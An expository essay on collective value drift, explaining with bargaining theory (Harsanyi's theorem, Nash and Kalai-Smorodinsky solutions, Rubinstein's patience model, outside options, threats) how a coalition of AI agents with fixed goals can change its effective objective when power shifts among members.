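# How a coalition's values drift when power shifts among AI agents whose own goals stay fixed

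## What it means for a coalition of agents to have values

A coalition is a group of agents that act together under an agreement because each expects to do better than it would alone. Cartels are coalitions, as are political parties that share a cabinet. AI systems that work for different owners could form one by pooling machines or money and agreeing on a joint plan. Outsiders tend to talk about what a coalition wants, as if it were a single agent. This often works well enough, because one goal can explain the pattern in the group's choices.

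Collective value drift occurs when a coalition's goals change even though its members' goals stay the same. For example, if one member grows stronger and wins better terms, the group begins to pursue different things. This matters for AI because much safety research aims to keep the goals of one system stable, and the goals of a coalition could still change even if every system in it were perfectly stable.

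### Two agents and one cluster

Suppose agents A and B share a computing cluster of 100 machines. A wants to run weather models on it, B wants to search for new proteins, and neither cares about the other's project. Both are fixed-value agents, meaning their own goals do not change over the period in question.

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an agent wants, including how it trades off risks. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give the agent's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the chance of the best outcome in a gamble between best and worst that the agent considers equally good. Suppose agent A considers having 25 machines in a cluster of 100 as good as an even chance of having all or none. Then 25 machines have a utility of 0.5 for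 A, and the first 25 matter as much to it as the other 75. The square root of A's share of the cluster gives this value (the root of 0.25 is 0.5), so let that be A's utility function, and let B's be the square root of its own share.

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which no member can gain without another losing. Here it contains every split that leaves no machine idle, including an even split and a split of 99 machines to 1. A and B can therefore agree that they should be on the frontier but disagree about where.

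Now suppose an outsider finds 80 machines working on weather and 20 on proteins. The coalition's effective objective is the single goal that would explain what it does as a whole. One candidate is the sum of the two utilities with A's counted twice, which is largest at exactly 80 to 20. Counting the two equally would give 50 to 50, and counting A's three times would give 90 to 10. These multipliers are the members' bargaining weights, which economists call Pareto weights.

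### Harsanyi's theorem

Why add the utilities, though, when the coalition might multiply them, or look only at whichever member is doing worse? The standard answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, who was looking for a foundation for utilitarian ethics and had no interest in coalitions of machines. He proved that a group's ranking of outcomes must take the form of a weighted sum if it meets a few conditions that look mild. For two members, with U1 as A's utility and U2 as B's,

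W = w1U1 + w2U2

where W is the value of an outcome to the group. (A constant can go on the end, but it never affects a choice.) Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists three conditions, and a fourth usually goes unstated:

1. Each member ranks gambles by expected utility, that is, by the utility of each possible result multiplied by its probability.
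2. The group ranks gambles by expected utility too.
3. If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also strictly prefers it, so does the group. This is the Pareto condition.
4. Everyone uses the same probabilities.

The proof is short enough to work through using the cluster example, and it follows Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's two-person version. The coalition assigns a value of 0 to an idle cluster, and the proof finds the value it must assign to the even split, with 50 machines each.

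A coalition might have to choose between two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives A and B 50 machines each, and tails leaves the whole cluster idle. In the second, heads gives A its 50 machines and leaves B's idle, and tails gives B its 50 and leaves A's idle. Under both gambles, each agent has an even chance of getting 50 machines or none. Neither agent has a reason to prefer one gamble to the other, so by the Pareto condition the coalition has no reason to either.

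Next take the outcome in which only A's 50 machines run. A values this as much as a 71% chance of having the entire cluster, since the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71. B gets nothing either way, so the coalition must also value the two equally. The outcome is therefore worth w1U1 to the coalition, where U1 is the 0.71 and w1 is the coalition's value for A having everything and B having nothing. The same reasoning for B gives w2U2. Since the two gambles are worth the same and an idle cluster is worth nothing, half of W equals half of w1U1 plus half of w2U2. Doubling both sides gives the formula, W = w1U1 + w2U2.

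In the first coin-toss gamble A and B always fare alike, and in the second one of them always does better than the other, so anyone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to prefer the first. Greaves notes that critics have used this objection against the Pareto condition. The objection is weaker against a coalition of A and B, because there is no third party to hold the egalitarian value, and if A or B held it, it would already be part of that agent's utility function. Greaves's own subject, the long debate over whether these utilities measure anyone's well-being, also matters little here, because the utilities only have to represent what A and B would choose.

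The requirement that members share probabilities is more serious. Suppose A is nearly certain that a shipment of new machines will arrive next month and B thinks it unlikely. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out a proof that two members who differ in both tastes and beliefs cannot have a group ranking that meets the other conditions, provided they rank at least one pair of options alike. With two possible states (shipment or no shipment), the coalition's expected value has two terms, each using the coalition's own probability. The weighted sum of the members' expected values has four terms, because A's probabilities apply to A's utilities and B's to B's. The four terms reduce to two only if the probabilities match, the utilities match, or one member has a weight of zero.

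*Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a paper on machines that act for two parties at once, recovers Harsanyi's formula as the special case in which the parties share their beliefs. The machine then uses the same pair of weights for as long as it runs. When beliefs differ, the weights in an efficient policy can shift as evidence comes in. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, suggests imposing one set of probabilities on everybody, such as those of the aggregating system. That may suit a household robot with two owners, but rival agents would have to be persuaded to accept it. Pitis also proved that the conditions conflict when the coalition must still prefer tomorrow what it plans today and its members have different discount factors (the number by which an agent multiplies the value of a benefit for each period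 of delay).

Even when all its conditions hold, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights. Mongin and Pivato point out that the strict form of the Pareto condition makes them positive, but nothing makes them equal. Harsanyi accepted this. He assigned the weights to a social observer and recognised that different observers would choose different ones. A coalition has no such observer, so its weights have to come from dealings among its members, which depend on what each brings, what each could get by leaving, and how long each can hold out. Any split on the frontier of the cluster that gives both agents something is consistent with the theorem for some pair of positive weights.

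### A weight needs a scale

"A has twice B's weight" doesn't by itself establish who is in charge, because weights have meaning only relative to the scales chosen for the agents' utilities. As Greaves explains, if some function u represents an agent's choices among gambles, then so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. Doubling every number on A's scale leaves A the same agent, just as switching a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the day equally warm.

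On the cluster, equal weights produce a 50–50 split when both agents' scales run from 0 to 1, but an 80–20 split when A's scale runs from 0 to 2. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this freedom to choose scales that make both weights 1, which is always possible. The group then simply adds the agents' utilities, and the choice of scales carries all the information about who gets what.

To study drift, we only need to ask how weights change over time, such as whether A's weight has risen since last year. We can answer that without comparing A's satisfaction with B's, as long as the same two scales apply on both dates. Asking whether A has more weight than it deserves does require such a comparison, and economists have proposed several ways to make one. One is to run everybody's scale from 0 at their worst to 1 at their best, as above. Another is Francis Edgeworth's 1881 proposal to treat the smallest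 improvements that different people can notice as equal. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, revive this idea and prove that, under a weak condition on a society's preferences, people's weights must be inversely proportional to their just-noticeable differences. The argument relies on the limits of human perception, and it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for software.

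A shift in power can change a coalition's values only if its members want different things. If they share one utility function, the weights cannot matter on any scale. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), a formal treatment of when several agents count as one, includes an example in which two agents with the same utility function each choose 0 or 1. An observer may then be able to redescribe the pair as a single agent that chooses both digits. If A and B were like that, every pair of positive weights would describe their coalition equally well, and B could lose all its power without changing the coalition's values.

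### Drift and its look-alikes

Collective value drift is a change in the coalition's effective objective while every member's goals stay the same. In the notation above, U1 and U2 are fixed and the ratio of w1 to w2 changes. Only the ratio matters, because doubling both weights doesn't change any of the coalition's choices.

Suppose the split on the cluster goes from 50–50 to 80–20 over a year. Drift is one possible explanation. A may have found another cluster it could move to, threatened to leave, and gotten terms that amount to a weight of 2 against B's 1.

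B's values might have changed. If B's owner retrains it to care about the weather as well as proteins, the coalition will run more weather models even though no agent's power has changed. Most people in AI safety use "value drift" to mean this kind of change within a single agent.

The split might instead have changed because the world did. Suppose A values the amount of weather modelling done, not the machines themselves, and new software lets each machine do four times as much of it. A's utility from any given share of the cluster then doubles, because the square root of 4 is 2. With weights still equal, the best split is 80–20, the same split that doubling A's weight would have produced. New information can also move machines to weather under the old weights, for example if both agents learn that the protein search has almost no chance of finding anything.

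So the split alone can't show whether the coalition's values have drifted. A better test is whether the coalition would have chosen the same split in today's circumstances before power shifted. Under Harsanyi's conditions, as Pitis stresses, the same weights apply in every state of the world, so A and B could have written down at the start of the year what they would do if weather software became four times faster. If they would have written "80–20", the coalition's values haven't drifted.

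Careless measurement can also make power appear to shift when it hasn't. Suppose an auditor rescales each agent's utility every year so that the agent's best attainable outcome always scores 1. After the software improves, A's best outcome is twice as good on the old scale, so the auditor halves all of A's numbers. The auditor must then give A a weight of 2 to explain the 80–20 split, and mistakenly reports a shift of power.

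### An early statement

The idea appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much early discussion of AI risk, in a comment on the post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, which was online by 14 April 2011. The post quotes the 2009 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which describes the safety problem as designing a mechanism for AI systems to evolve under checks and balances while keeping their utility functions friendly. Readers argued over whether this fairly represented Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk whom the textbook cites.

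One commenter preferred a coalition of many agents, both human and machine, to a singleton, a single AI that dominates everything else. The commenter wrote that a singleton has to grow by modifying itself and will try to keep its utility function intact as it does, while a coalition grows by enlisting new members. A coalition's internal politics can also change, since agents that are willing to wait for their rewards gain power over agents that want them now, and "as the political balance shifts, so does the effective composite utility function." Someone replied that a single creature could also grow by assimilation and compromise if its designers gave it the values for that.

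The commenter gives no model but states the whole idea, including one cause of the shift (patience). Just before this passage, the commenter says that the composite will not itself be a rational agent because it might, for example, divide its donations between two charities. But if it isn't a rational agent, it is unclear how it can have a utility function.

Dividing resources is not in itself evidence of irrationality. A and B's coalition divides its machines because each agent benefits less from each additional one, so dividing them maximises a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. By contrast, if a charitable gift is too small to change how much good the next dollar does, a maximiser should give all of it to whichever charity scores higher, and splitting it is rational only if the charities tie. A coalition that divided everything out of habit, regardless of the returns, would break Harsanyi's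 second condition, and the composite utility function would then fit its behaviour only roughly.

### If no agent has a utility function written down

So far we have assumed that A and B have utility functions, but many AI researchers doubt that real systems will have them in a form anyone could write out. Even if a powerful system behaves like a maximiser, whatever it maximises may be encoded in a neural network and mixed up with everything else the network does. Two such systems could hardly add their utility functions together, because neither could write out its own.

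People who expect AI agents to pool their goals, or even to merge into one agent, argue that the agents need not state their goals in a formula. In their view, it would be enough to find the part of each network that encodes its goals and then optimise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. If the goals are too entangled with the rest of the network for that, they expect somebody to build agents that have separable goals and are nearly as capable, and that will beat the entangled ones because they can cooperate better. Their broader fallback argument is that AI designers can search a far larger range of possible minds than evolution did, that some of those minds will be much better at coordinating than humans are, and that competition will favour them.

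The first part of this answer runs into the problem of scales, because the raw outputs of two networks come in arbitrary units. A plain average would therefore favour one agent or the other by an accident of training. Defenders of the idea come close to conceding this when they say the agents would probably have to look inside each other's networks to settle the weights. The second part is a guess that agents with separable goals would lose little capability, and it could be wrong. The fallback is more plausible, but it is an argument about coordination in general, and agents might coordinate very well through contracts or habit without adding anything up.

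A LessWrong discussion, *another argument against maximizer centric alignment*, distinguishes two claims: that an expected-utility maximiser is a good approximate description of a powerful agent, and that the system will contain an explicit utility function from the moment someone turns it on. Collective value drift requires only the first claim, which must hold for the coalition as well as its members.

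A market's objective can drift even though it exists only as a description of what the market does. Argenziano and Gilboa show that a competitive market reaches an allocation that maximises a weighted sum of the traders' utilities, with weights that follow a "one dollar one vote" principle. No trader has that sum as a goal, and nobody computes it. Yet if money moves from one group of buyers to another, the weights move with it, and the market produces different goods although nobody's tastes have changed.

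When the weighted sum is only a description of the coalition's choices, nobody can work with the weights directly. A and B cannot write "2 to 1" into a contract if neither can compute the utilities that the numbers multiply. An outsider has to infer the weights from past choices, which works only to the extent that those choices are consistent. Suppose the cluster also has storage, and each agent values its share of storage in the same way as its share of machines and adds the two values together. If the coalition gives A 80% of the machines but 20% of the storage, the split of machines implies weights of 2 to 1 in A's favour and the split of storage implies 2 to 1 in B's, so no single pair of weights fits both. A and B would each do better if they split both resources evenly, which means the coalition is not on its Pareto frontier. If its behaviour then changed, an outsider could not describe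 the change as a shift from one pair of weights to another.

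## How bargaining power becomes a weight

Under Harsanyi's theorem, a coalition's goal is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the weights could be almost anything. Bargaining theory narrows them down by predicting which point on the Pareto frontier two agents will agree on. The slope of the frontier at that point gives the weights. If A and B stop where B would lose 1.4 units of utility for A to gain one more, their coalition counts A's units 1.4 times as heavily as B's.

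In the example of A and B's cluster, now let each agent's utility be the square root of the number of machines it gets, so that it runs from 0 to 10. If no machine is idle, u1² + u2² = 100, where u1 and u2 are A's and B's utilities. On a graph, this frontier is a quarter of a circle.

### Nash's solution

The terms A and B will accept depend on what happens if they fail to agree. The disagreement point, written (d1, d2), is what each of them gets in that case. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two rational bargainers who know each other's preferences and are "equal in bargaining skill". Nash required that the deal be on the frontier, that it not depend on the scales chosen for the utilities, and that the two gain equally if their positions are mirror images. The last condition is less obvious. If they would choose some deal from a long list, they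 must still choose it after someone strikes other deals off the list. Only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains:

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2)

If both agents get nothing without an agreement, the product is largest when each gets 50 machines.

Nash's proof also shows where the weights come from. If we measure each agent's gain in units of what it gains from the deal with the largest product of gains, that deal becomes the point (1, 1). No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which is the largest possible. All the available deals therefore lie on or below a straight line through (1, 1), and Nash could fit them inside a larger, symmetrical set with that line as its edge. In the larger set the agents must choose (1, 1), because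 it is the only point on the edge where they gain equally. Removing the extra deals doesn't change their choice, so they choose (1, 1) in the original problem too.

In Nash's units, then, the chosen deal maximises the plain sum of the gains. To return to the original units, we divide A's gain by what A gains at the deal and B's by what B gains there. These divisors are the source of the weights:

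w1 : w2 = 1/(u1 − d1) : 1/(u2 − d2)

An agent that gains little from the agreement therefore has a high weight, because it has little to lose if the talks fail and can insist that the others give up a lot for each unit it concedes.

In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, swap possessions without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the scales Nash gave them, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the formula gives Jack 2.4 times Bill's weight. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so giving it to Jack makes sense for the pair only if Jack counts at least twice as much as Bill. The knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack, so giving it to Bill makes sense only if Jack counts at most three times as much. Any ratio between 2 and 3 would explain the same swap, because the frontier has a corner at that point and no single slope.

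### A better fallback

Now suppose A gains a fallback worth as much to it as 16 of the cluster's machines. Its disagreement payoff rises from 0 to 4, while B's stays at 0. On a circular frontier the slope makes the weights proportional to u1 and u2, and Nash's rule makes them proportional to 1/(u1 − 4) and 1/u2. Both conditions hold only where u2² = u1(u1 − 4), which puts the deal at about (8.14, 5.81). A gets 66 machines and B gets 34. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, A's rises from 0.50 to 0.58. The coalition now does a good deal more weather modelling, although neither agent's goals have changed.

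The size of the change depends on the bargaining rule. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces some of Nash's conditions and obtains a different unique solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. A could gain at most 6, by taking the whole cluster. B could gain at most 9.17, because A would refuse any deal that left it with fewer than 16 machines. The rule gives each agent 66% of its maximum gain, for utilities of about (7.96, 6.05).

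A third rule adds these fractions together and maximises the total. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives it from a general method for combining people's preferences. Each agent's utility is scaled to run from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at the best outcome the other would accept. A's better fallback shortens its range from 10 to 6, so each unit A gains within that range adds 1/6 to the total instead of 1/10.

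| Rule | Machines for A | Machines for B | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 63 | 37 | 0.57 |
| Nash | 66 | 34 | 0.58 |
| Sum of normalised gains | 70 | 30 | 0.60 |

All three rules gave a 50–50 split before A had its fallback. With the fallback, A's weight rises under all three, but the rise is slightly more than 1.5 times as large under the last rule as under the first (0.104 against 0.068 before rounding).

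### Unequal bargaining power

Two agents can have identical fallbacks and still bargain unequally. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) describes how the economist Ehud Kalai handled this in 1977 by dropping Nash's symmetry condition. The agents then maximise

(u1 − d1)^a × (u2 − d2)^(1−a)

where a is A's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. Kalai also showed that a game of this kind is equivalent to an ordinary Nash bargain among more players. A power of 2/3, for example, works as though two copies of A were at the table with one B. The weights become

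w1 : w2 = a/(u1 − d1) : (1 − a)/(u2 − d2)

An agent's weight depends on both its bargaining power and its gain from the deal. If neither agent gets anything without a deal, A's share of the cluster equals its power, a, so a power of 0.8 gives A 80 of the 100 machines. A has four times B's power but only twice B's weight, because the formula divides each agent's power by its gain, and A's gain is twice B's.

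The 80–20 split and the 2-to-1 weights would be the same if A and B had equal power and A's fallback were worth 45 machines. An outsider who knows only the weights therefore can't tell whether A has more power or a better fallback. An outsider who also knows the disagreement point can work out each member's power, as *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020) does for any deal on the frontier where everyone has a positive weight. A's power is its weight times its gain, divided by the sum of weight times gain across all members.

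The same power number has different effects under different rules. Peitler's *Rational Bargaining* (2024) describes an asymmetric form of the normalised sum, which multiplies each agent's normalised utility by its power. Under this rule, a power of 0.8 would give A 94 of the machines.

Some value of a will fit any point on the frontier, so it is circular to infer A's power from the deal and then use it to explain the deal. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) calls the asymmetric solution meaningless without some mechanism that assigns the exponents, and proposes one from psychophysics, the study of how finely people perceive differences. For agents that are not people, it is more natural to base the exponents on how much each one loses by waiting.

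### Patience as power

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how patience can determine a deal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) work through the model in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. A and B take turns proposing how to divide a prize of size 1. Whoever receives an offer can accept it or make a counter-offer one round later. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the prize by a discount factor, δ1 for A and δ2 for B.

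Let x be what A gets when A proposes first, and y what B gets when B does. A has to offer B just enough that B won't prefer to wait a round, which is δ2y. So x = 1 − δ2y, and by the same reasoning y = 1 − δ1x. Together these give

x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2)

If each round of delay reduces the prize's value by 1% for A and 2% for B, A gets about 0.67 of the prize. The two agree at once. B accepts about a third because holding out would hurt B more than A.

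As the rounds get shorter, who goes first stops mattering, and the deal approaches an asymmetric Nash solution in which each agent's power is inversely proportional to its discount rate. A has twice B's power in this example, so it would get 67 of the cluster's machines and a weight of 0.59, about the same as when it had a fallback worth 16 machines.

Agents may settle because they are impatient or because they fear that talks will break down. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, found that the outcome approaches a Nash solution in both cases. When both forces are present, an agent's power is proportional to 1/(λ + ρ), where ρ is its discount rate and λ is the rate at which outside events end the talks. If the talks have a 10% chance of collapsing in each round, and a collapse leaves both agents with nothing, A's power falls from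 0.67 to 0.52. Its advantage nearly disappears because both agents are now mainly worried about a collapse.

This matters for drift because an agent's discount rate is arguably part of what it wants. If so, an agent with fixed values can't become more patient, and its patience helps set the weights but doesn't change them. But the risk that the talks collapse, and the other losses from delay, can change while everyone's goals stay the same. For example, an agent that has to pay for idle hardware during the talks is in a weaker position than one that doesn't.

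Two results limit how much we can rely on this model. The first is that the division depends on the form the costs take. If each round costs A and B a fixed amount instead of a percentage, and A proposes first, A gets everything when its cost is even slightly below B's, but only an amount equal to B's cost when its own is slightly higher. The second result is a worse problem and concerns coalitions of three or more. If three equally patient agents take turns proposing and all must agree, patience alone doesn't determine the weights, because any division can be an equilibrium when their discount factor is at least one half.

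### Stalling and leaving

In the example of the 16 machines, A could use its fallback for as long as there was no agreement. Many alternatives are available only to an agent that leaves for good. For example, A may be able to rent 16 machines elsewhere only if it quits the cluster permanently. This is called an outside option, and in the standard model it affects the deal only if it is better for A than the deal A would otherwise get.

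A gets 50 machines under an equal bargain. If A threatens to leave for an offer worth 16 machines, B can ignore the threat because A would be worse off leaving. If the offer rises to 64 machines, B has to match it, but gives no more because A can't credibly demand more. A then gets 64 machines and a weight of 0.57. If the same offer were treated as A's disagreement payoff, Nash's formula would give A 87 machines.

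Binmore and colleagues point out that economists who study wages have often mistaken the outside option for the disagreement point. In a strike, the disagreement point is what each side lives on while the strike continues, and the outside option is the job a worker could take at another firm. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) reports a test with real bargainers, in which the prediction that unused outside options are irrelevant did well against the conventional method.

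Under this principle, A's outside offers could improve for years without changing the coalition's goal. Once the offers were worth more than the current deal, each further improvement would change it.

The principle depends on details of the procedure, though. It assumes that an agent must hear an offer from the other side before leaving, which gives the other side a last chance to keep it. Avner Shaked studied what happens if an agent can instead leave immediately after the other refuses its offer, as a trader on the telephone might. "This is my final offer" is then credible in some equilibria but not in others, so the outside option may matter after all. Binmore and his co-authors also found it worrying that a related model by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten led to strikingly different conclusions. Software agents that can close a connection at any moment may be more like telephone traders,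 and the principle would then be a poor guide to how they bargain.

### Threats

An agent can also gain power by making disagreement worse for the other side. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover threats by adding a stage before the bargaining in which each agent commits to what it will do if the talks fail. The two commitments fix the disagreement point, and the agents then bargain from there as before.

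Suppose A and B each have a reserve worth 16 machines to use while there is no deal. Their positions are equal, so they split the cluster 50–50. Now B commits to jamming A's reserve if the talks fail. This would leave A with nothing and use up most of B's own reserve, leaving the equivalent of 4 machines. The disagreement point moves from (4, 4) to (0, 2). B's fallback is worse, but A's has fallen further, so B now gets 58 machines. B's weight rises to 0.54, even though the attack never takes place. If A could make the same threat and both reserves would be lost, the split would return to 50–50.

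Nash proved that this game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement. The result requires binding threats. Otherwise, B would have no reason to spend its own reserve on an attack after the talks had failed, and A could point this out. The economist Thomas Schelling argued, with many examples, that real bargainers find such commitments very hard to make. So B's power depends on its ability to commit itself to carrying out its threat, as well as on the damage it could do.

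### When the frontier is straight

So far every shift in power has moved the weights, because the frontier is curved and each point on it has a different slope. Suppose instead that A and B value each additional machine as much as the last, so that each one's utility is the number of machines it gets. The frontier is then the straight line u1 + u2 = 100.

Under Nash's rule with nothing to fall back on, A and B again split the cluster 50–50. If A has a fallback worth 40 machines, it gets 70. Both then gain 30 from the deal, so the formula gives them equal weights. If A has no fallback but a bargaining power of 0.8, it gets 80 machines, and the weights are 0.8/80 and 0.2/20, which are also equal. The weights stay equal however strong A becomes, because the possible splits lie on a straight line, which has the same slope everywhere.

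With equal weights, every split scores 100, so the weighted sum doesn't favour any of them. If the weights differ even slightly, the sum is largest when one agent gets everything. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), which measures how far apart bargaining rules can be, includes a similar case in which one end of a nearly straight frontier is raised by a tiny amount. The plain sum then selects that end, while Nash's solution stays close to the middle.

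On a straight frontier, the chosen point can move without changing the weights, so the weights are a poor record of drift. Someone who tracked only the weights would report no change while the cluster went from 50–50 to 80–20. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues for bargaining solutions that select a point on the frontier directly, rather than first putting the utilities on a common scale and then adding them up. This seems right for a straight frontier.

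Straight frontiers are common in business because the two sides can pay each other money. If both value each dollar equally, they do best to choose the plan with the largest total value and then bargain over the payment. Nash noted this in 1950. *Nash Equilibria in Optimal Reinsurance Bargaining* (2019) gives a more realistic case, in which an insurer pays another firm a premium to take on some of its losses. When the second firm has more bargaining power, the premium rises, but the firms divide the losses the same way.

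A coalition of AI agents with something like money might behave similarly. Power would then determine who pays whom, and the coalition's projects would stay the same. A and B can't do this, because each would use a payment only to get more machines for its own project.

### Whether a bargained group has one goal

Suppose now that the cluster can't be divided, so either A or B gets all of it. Under Nash's rule, the agents should toss a fair coin. Giving the cluster to either agent outright makes the product of their gains 1 × 0 = 0, but the coin toss gives each an expected gain of one half, for a product of one quarter.

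An expected-utility maximiser couldn't prefer a coin toss to both heads and tails, because it values the toss at the average of the two, and an average can't be higher than both. Peitler and Schlag use an example of this preference to prove that neither Nash's solution nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's can come from a group that ranks gambles by expected utility. A group that followed either solution would violate the independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it after the same chance of some third outcome is mixed into both.

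Some writers on AI think the axiom should be dropped. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, groups Nash bargaining with other methods that maximise the expected logarithm of a quantity. The logarithm of Nash's product is a sum of logarithms, with the bargaining powers acting as probabilities. Garrabrant defends violating the axiom with the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob. If their only options were Atlanta and Boston, they would move to Boston, because Bob's preference for it is stronger than Alice's for Atlanta. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. They agree to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because the plan as a whole is already so good for Bob.

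The usual objection is that someone could exploit the couple by waiting until the job falls through and then charging them a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse to pay, because they are sticking to a plan they chose for being fair across all the ways things could have gone.

In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo builds on this by describing an intelligent agent as a coalition of goals that bargain with one another. Ngo finds Garrabrant's case against the axiom persuasive and thinks that keeping old bargains matters in itself, as when the United States still balances states' rights against central power. The proposal has no formal model yet, and Ngo calls it speculative and vague.

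Defenders of the weighted sum reply that rationality requires independence. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, summarises Harsanyi's result as showing that importance weights are the only sane way to combine utility functions. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends the axiom by arguing that agents who violate it can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than they needed to be. *On The Independence Axiom* takes the other side, noting that the other three axioms of expected utility are relatively uncontroversial, while a great deal of the theory depends on this one.

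Peitler responds most directly to the argument for tossing a coin. People may like a public coin toss because they care about how others treat them, but then their utilities should include the procedure. A coin also breaks ties and stops a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. Without these reasons, Peitler sees no reason to prefer a secret coin toss to simply giving the item to someone. Professional arbitrators seem comfortable choosing one side. The American Arbitration Association reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases.

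Peitler also shows how agents could reach the normalised sum by bargaining. Each agent proposes an outcome and assigns every member a number between 0 and 1 for how good the outcome is for that member. If two proposals conflict, the one whose numbers have the higher total goes to the members for approval. A member can refuse and instead take a gamble that gives it its favourite outcome with a probability equal to the number claimed for it. A member will prefer the gamble if the proposal exaggerates its benefit, so exaggerated proposals fail.

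For a single bargain, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. With equal weights, the sum ranks the coin toss level with giving the cluster to either agent, so a coalition maximising the sum can toss the coin to break the tie. But if A's project improved even slightly, maximising the sum would give A the whole cluster for certain, which B would never have agreed to. A weighted sum can also reproduce the couple's choice of Atlanta. The chance of California raises Bob's gain from the plan, and by Nash's formula a larger gain means a lower weight. But the couple would have used different weights if California had never been possible, so no single weighted sum explains what they would do in both situations.

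The same thing can happen when the cluster is divisible. The new software that doubles A's utility from any given share moves a coalition with fixed equal weights to an 80–20 split. If A and B bargained afresh, they would stay at 50–50, because Nash's rule is unaffected by the change of scale. A's gain would then be twice B's, so A's weight would be half of B's. The coalition's effective objective would have changed even though both agents kept the same goals, fallbacks and bargaining power.

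Peitler's rule has the same effect here. It requires the group to maximise some expected utility in each bargain, but the utility function can differ between bargains. A and B could avoid the change by bargaining only once, over a plan that covers both cases, before they know whether the software will arrive.

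## How far outcomes move when the weights move

Suppose A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and B's falls to 0.2. A might end up with slightly more than half of the cluster, or with all of it, depending on how quickly additional machines become less valuable to the two agents as they get more of them.

### The sharing formula

Economists often describe this with constant relative risk aversion, which has a single parameter, s. An agent of this kind has the utility function

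u(x) = x^(1−s) / (1 − s)

where x is its number of machines. (If s is 1, the function is the logarithm of x.) One more machine adds x^(−s) to the agent's utility, so doubling its machines divides the value of the next one by 2^s. At s = 2 the next machine is worth a quarter as much as before, and at s = 1 half as much. The square root in the earlier examples is the case s = 0.5, apart from a change of scale. At s = 0 utility is linear, and every machine is worth the same.

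If A has x machines and B has y, the coalition can raise its weighted sum by moving machines to A for as long as the next one counts for more there. It should stop when

w1 x^(−s) = w2 y^(−s)

which rearranges to x/y = (w1/w2)^(1/s). Each agent's share is therefore proportional to its weight raised to the power 1/s.

If A has a weight of 0.8 and B has 0.2, the ratio is 4. At s = 2 the formula takes the square root, so A gets twice as many machines as B, or 67% of the cluster. At s = 1 A gets 80%, the same as its weight. At s = 0.5 the formula squares the ratio, and A gets 94%.

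*An Analytical Construction of Constantinides' Social Utility Function* (Maliar and Maliar, 2005) derives the formula for a whole economy and for values of s between 0 and 1. In this version, each member needs a minimum amount before it gets any benefit. The coalition covers everyone's minimum first and divides only what is left according to the weights. If A and B each need 20 machines to do anything useful, A's share at s = 0.5 falls from 94 machines to 76.

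With linear utility, the side with more weight gets everything, so raising A's weight from 0.49 to 0.51 takes A from no machines to 100. At s = 2, the same change would give A one more machine.

This reversal is a risk for a coalition that writes down its weights and then maximises the weighted sum, but not for one that bargains over the machines directly. Under Nash's bargaining rule, if the agents get nothing when they fail to agree, a bargaining power of 0.8 gives A 80 machines at any s below 1. The weight on A that would produce the same split in a weighted sum falls from 0.67 at s = 0.5 to 0.53 at s = 0.1.

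For nearly linear agents, then, a large shift in power barely changes the weights. An auditor who estimated A's weight at s = 0.1 with an error of 0.03 in either direction could predict anywhere from 55 to 93 machines.

### Growth when members differ

If A and B have different values of s, the division depends on the size of the cluster as well as on the weights. *How Suboptimal are Linear Sharing Rules?* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2016) describes the standard result for two investors. When there is little to share, the more risk-averse investor gets almost all of it, and as the total grows, the less risk-averse one gets almost every extra unit.

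Suppose s is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and their weights split 100 machines evenly. If the cluster grows to 1,000 machines and the weights stay the same, A gets 200 and B gets 800. If it shrinks to 10, A gets about 8.5. The coalition is maximising the same sum in each case, though an outsider looking at the larger cluster might conclude that B had taken over.

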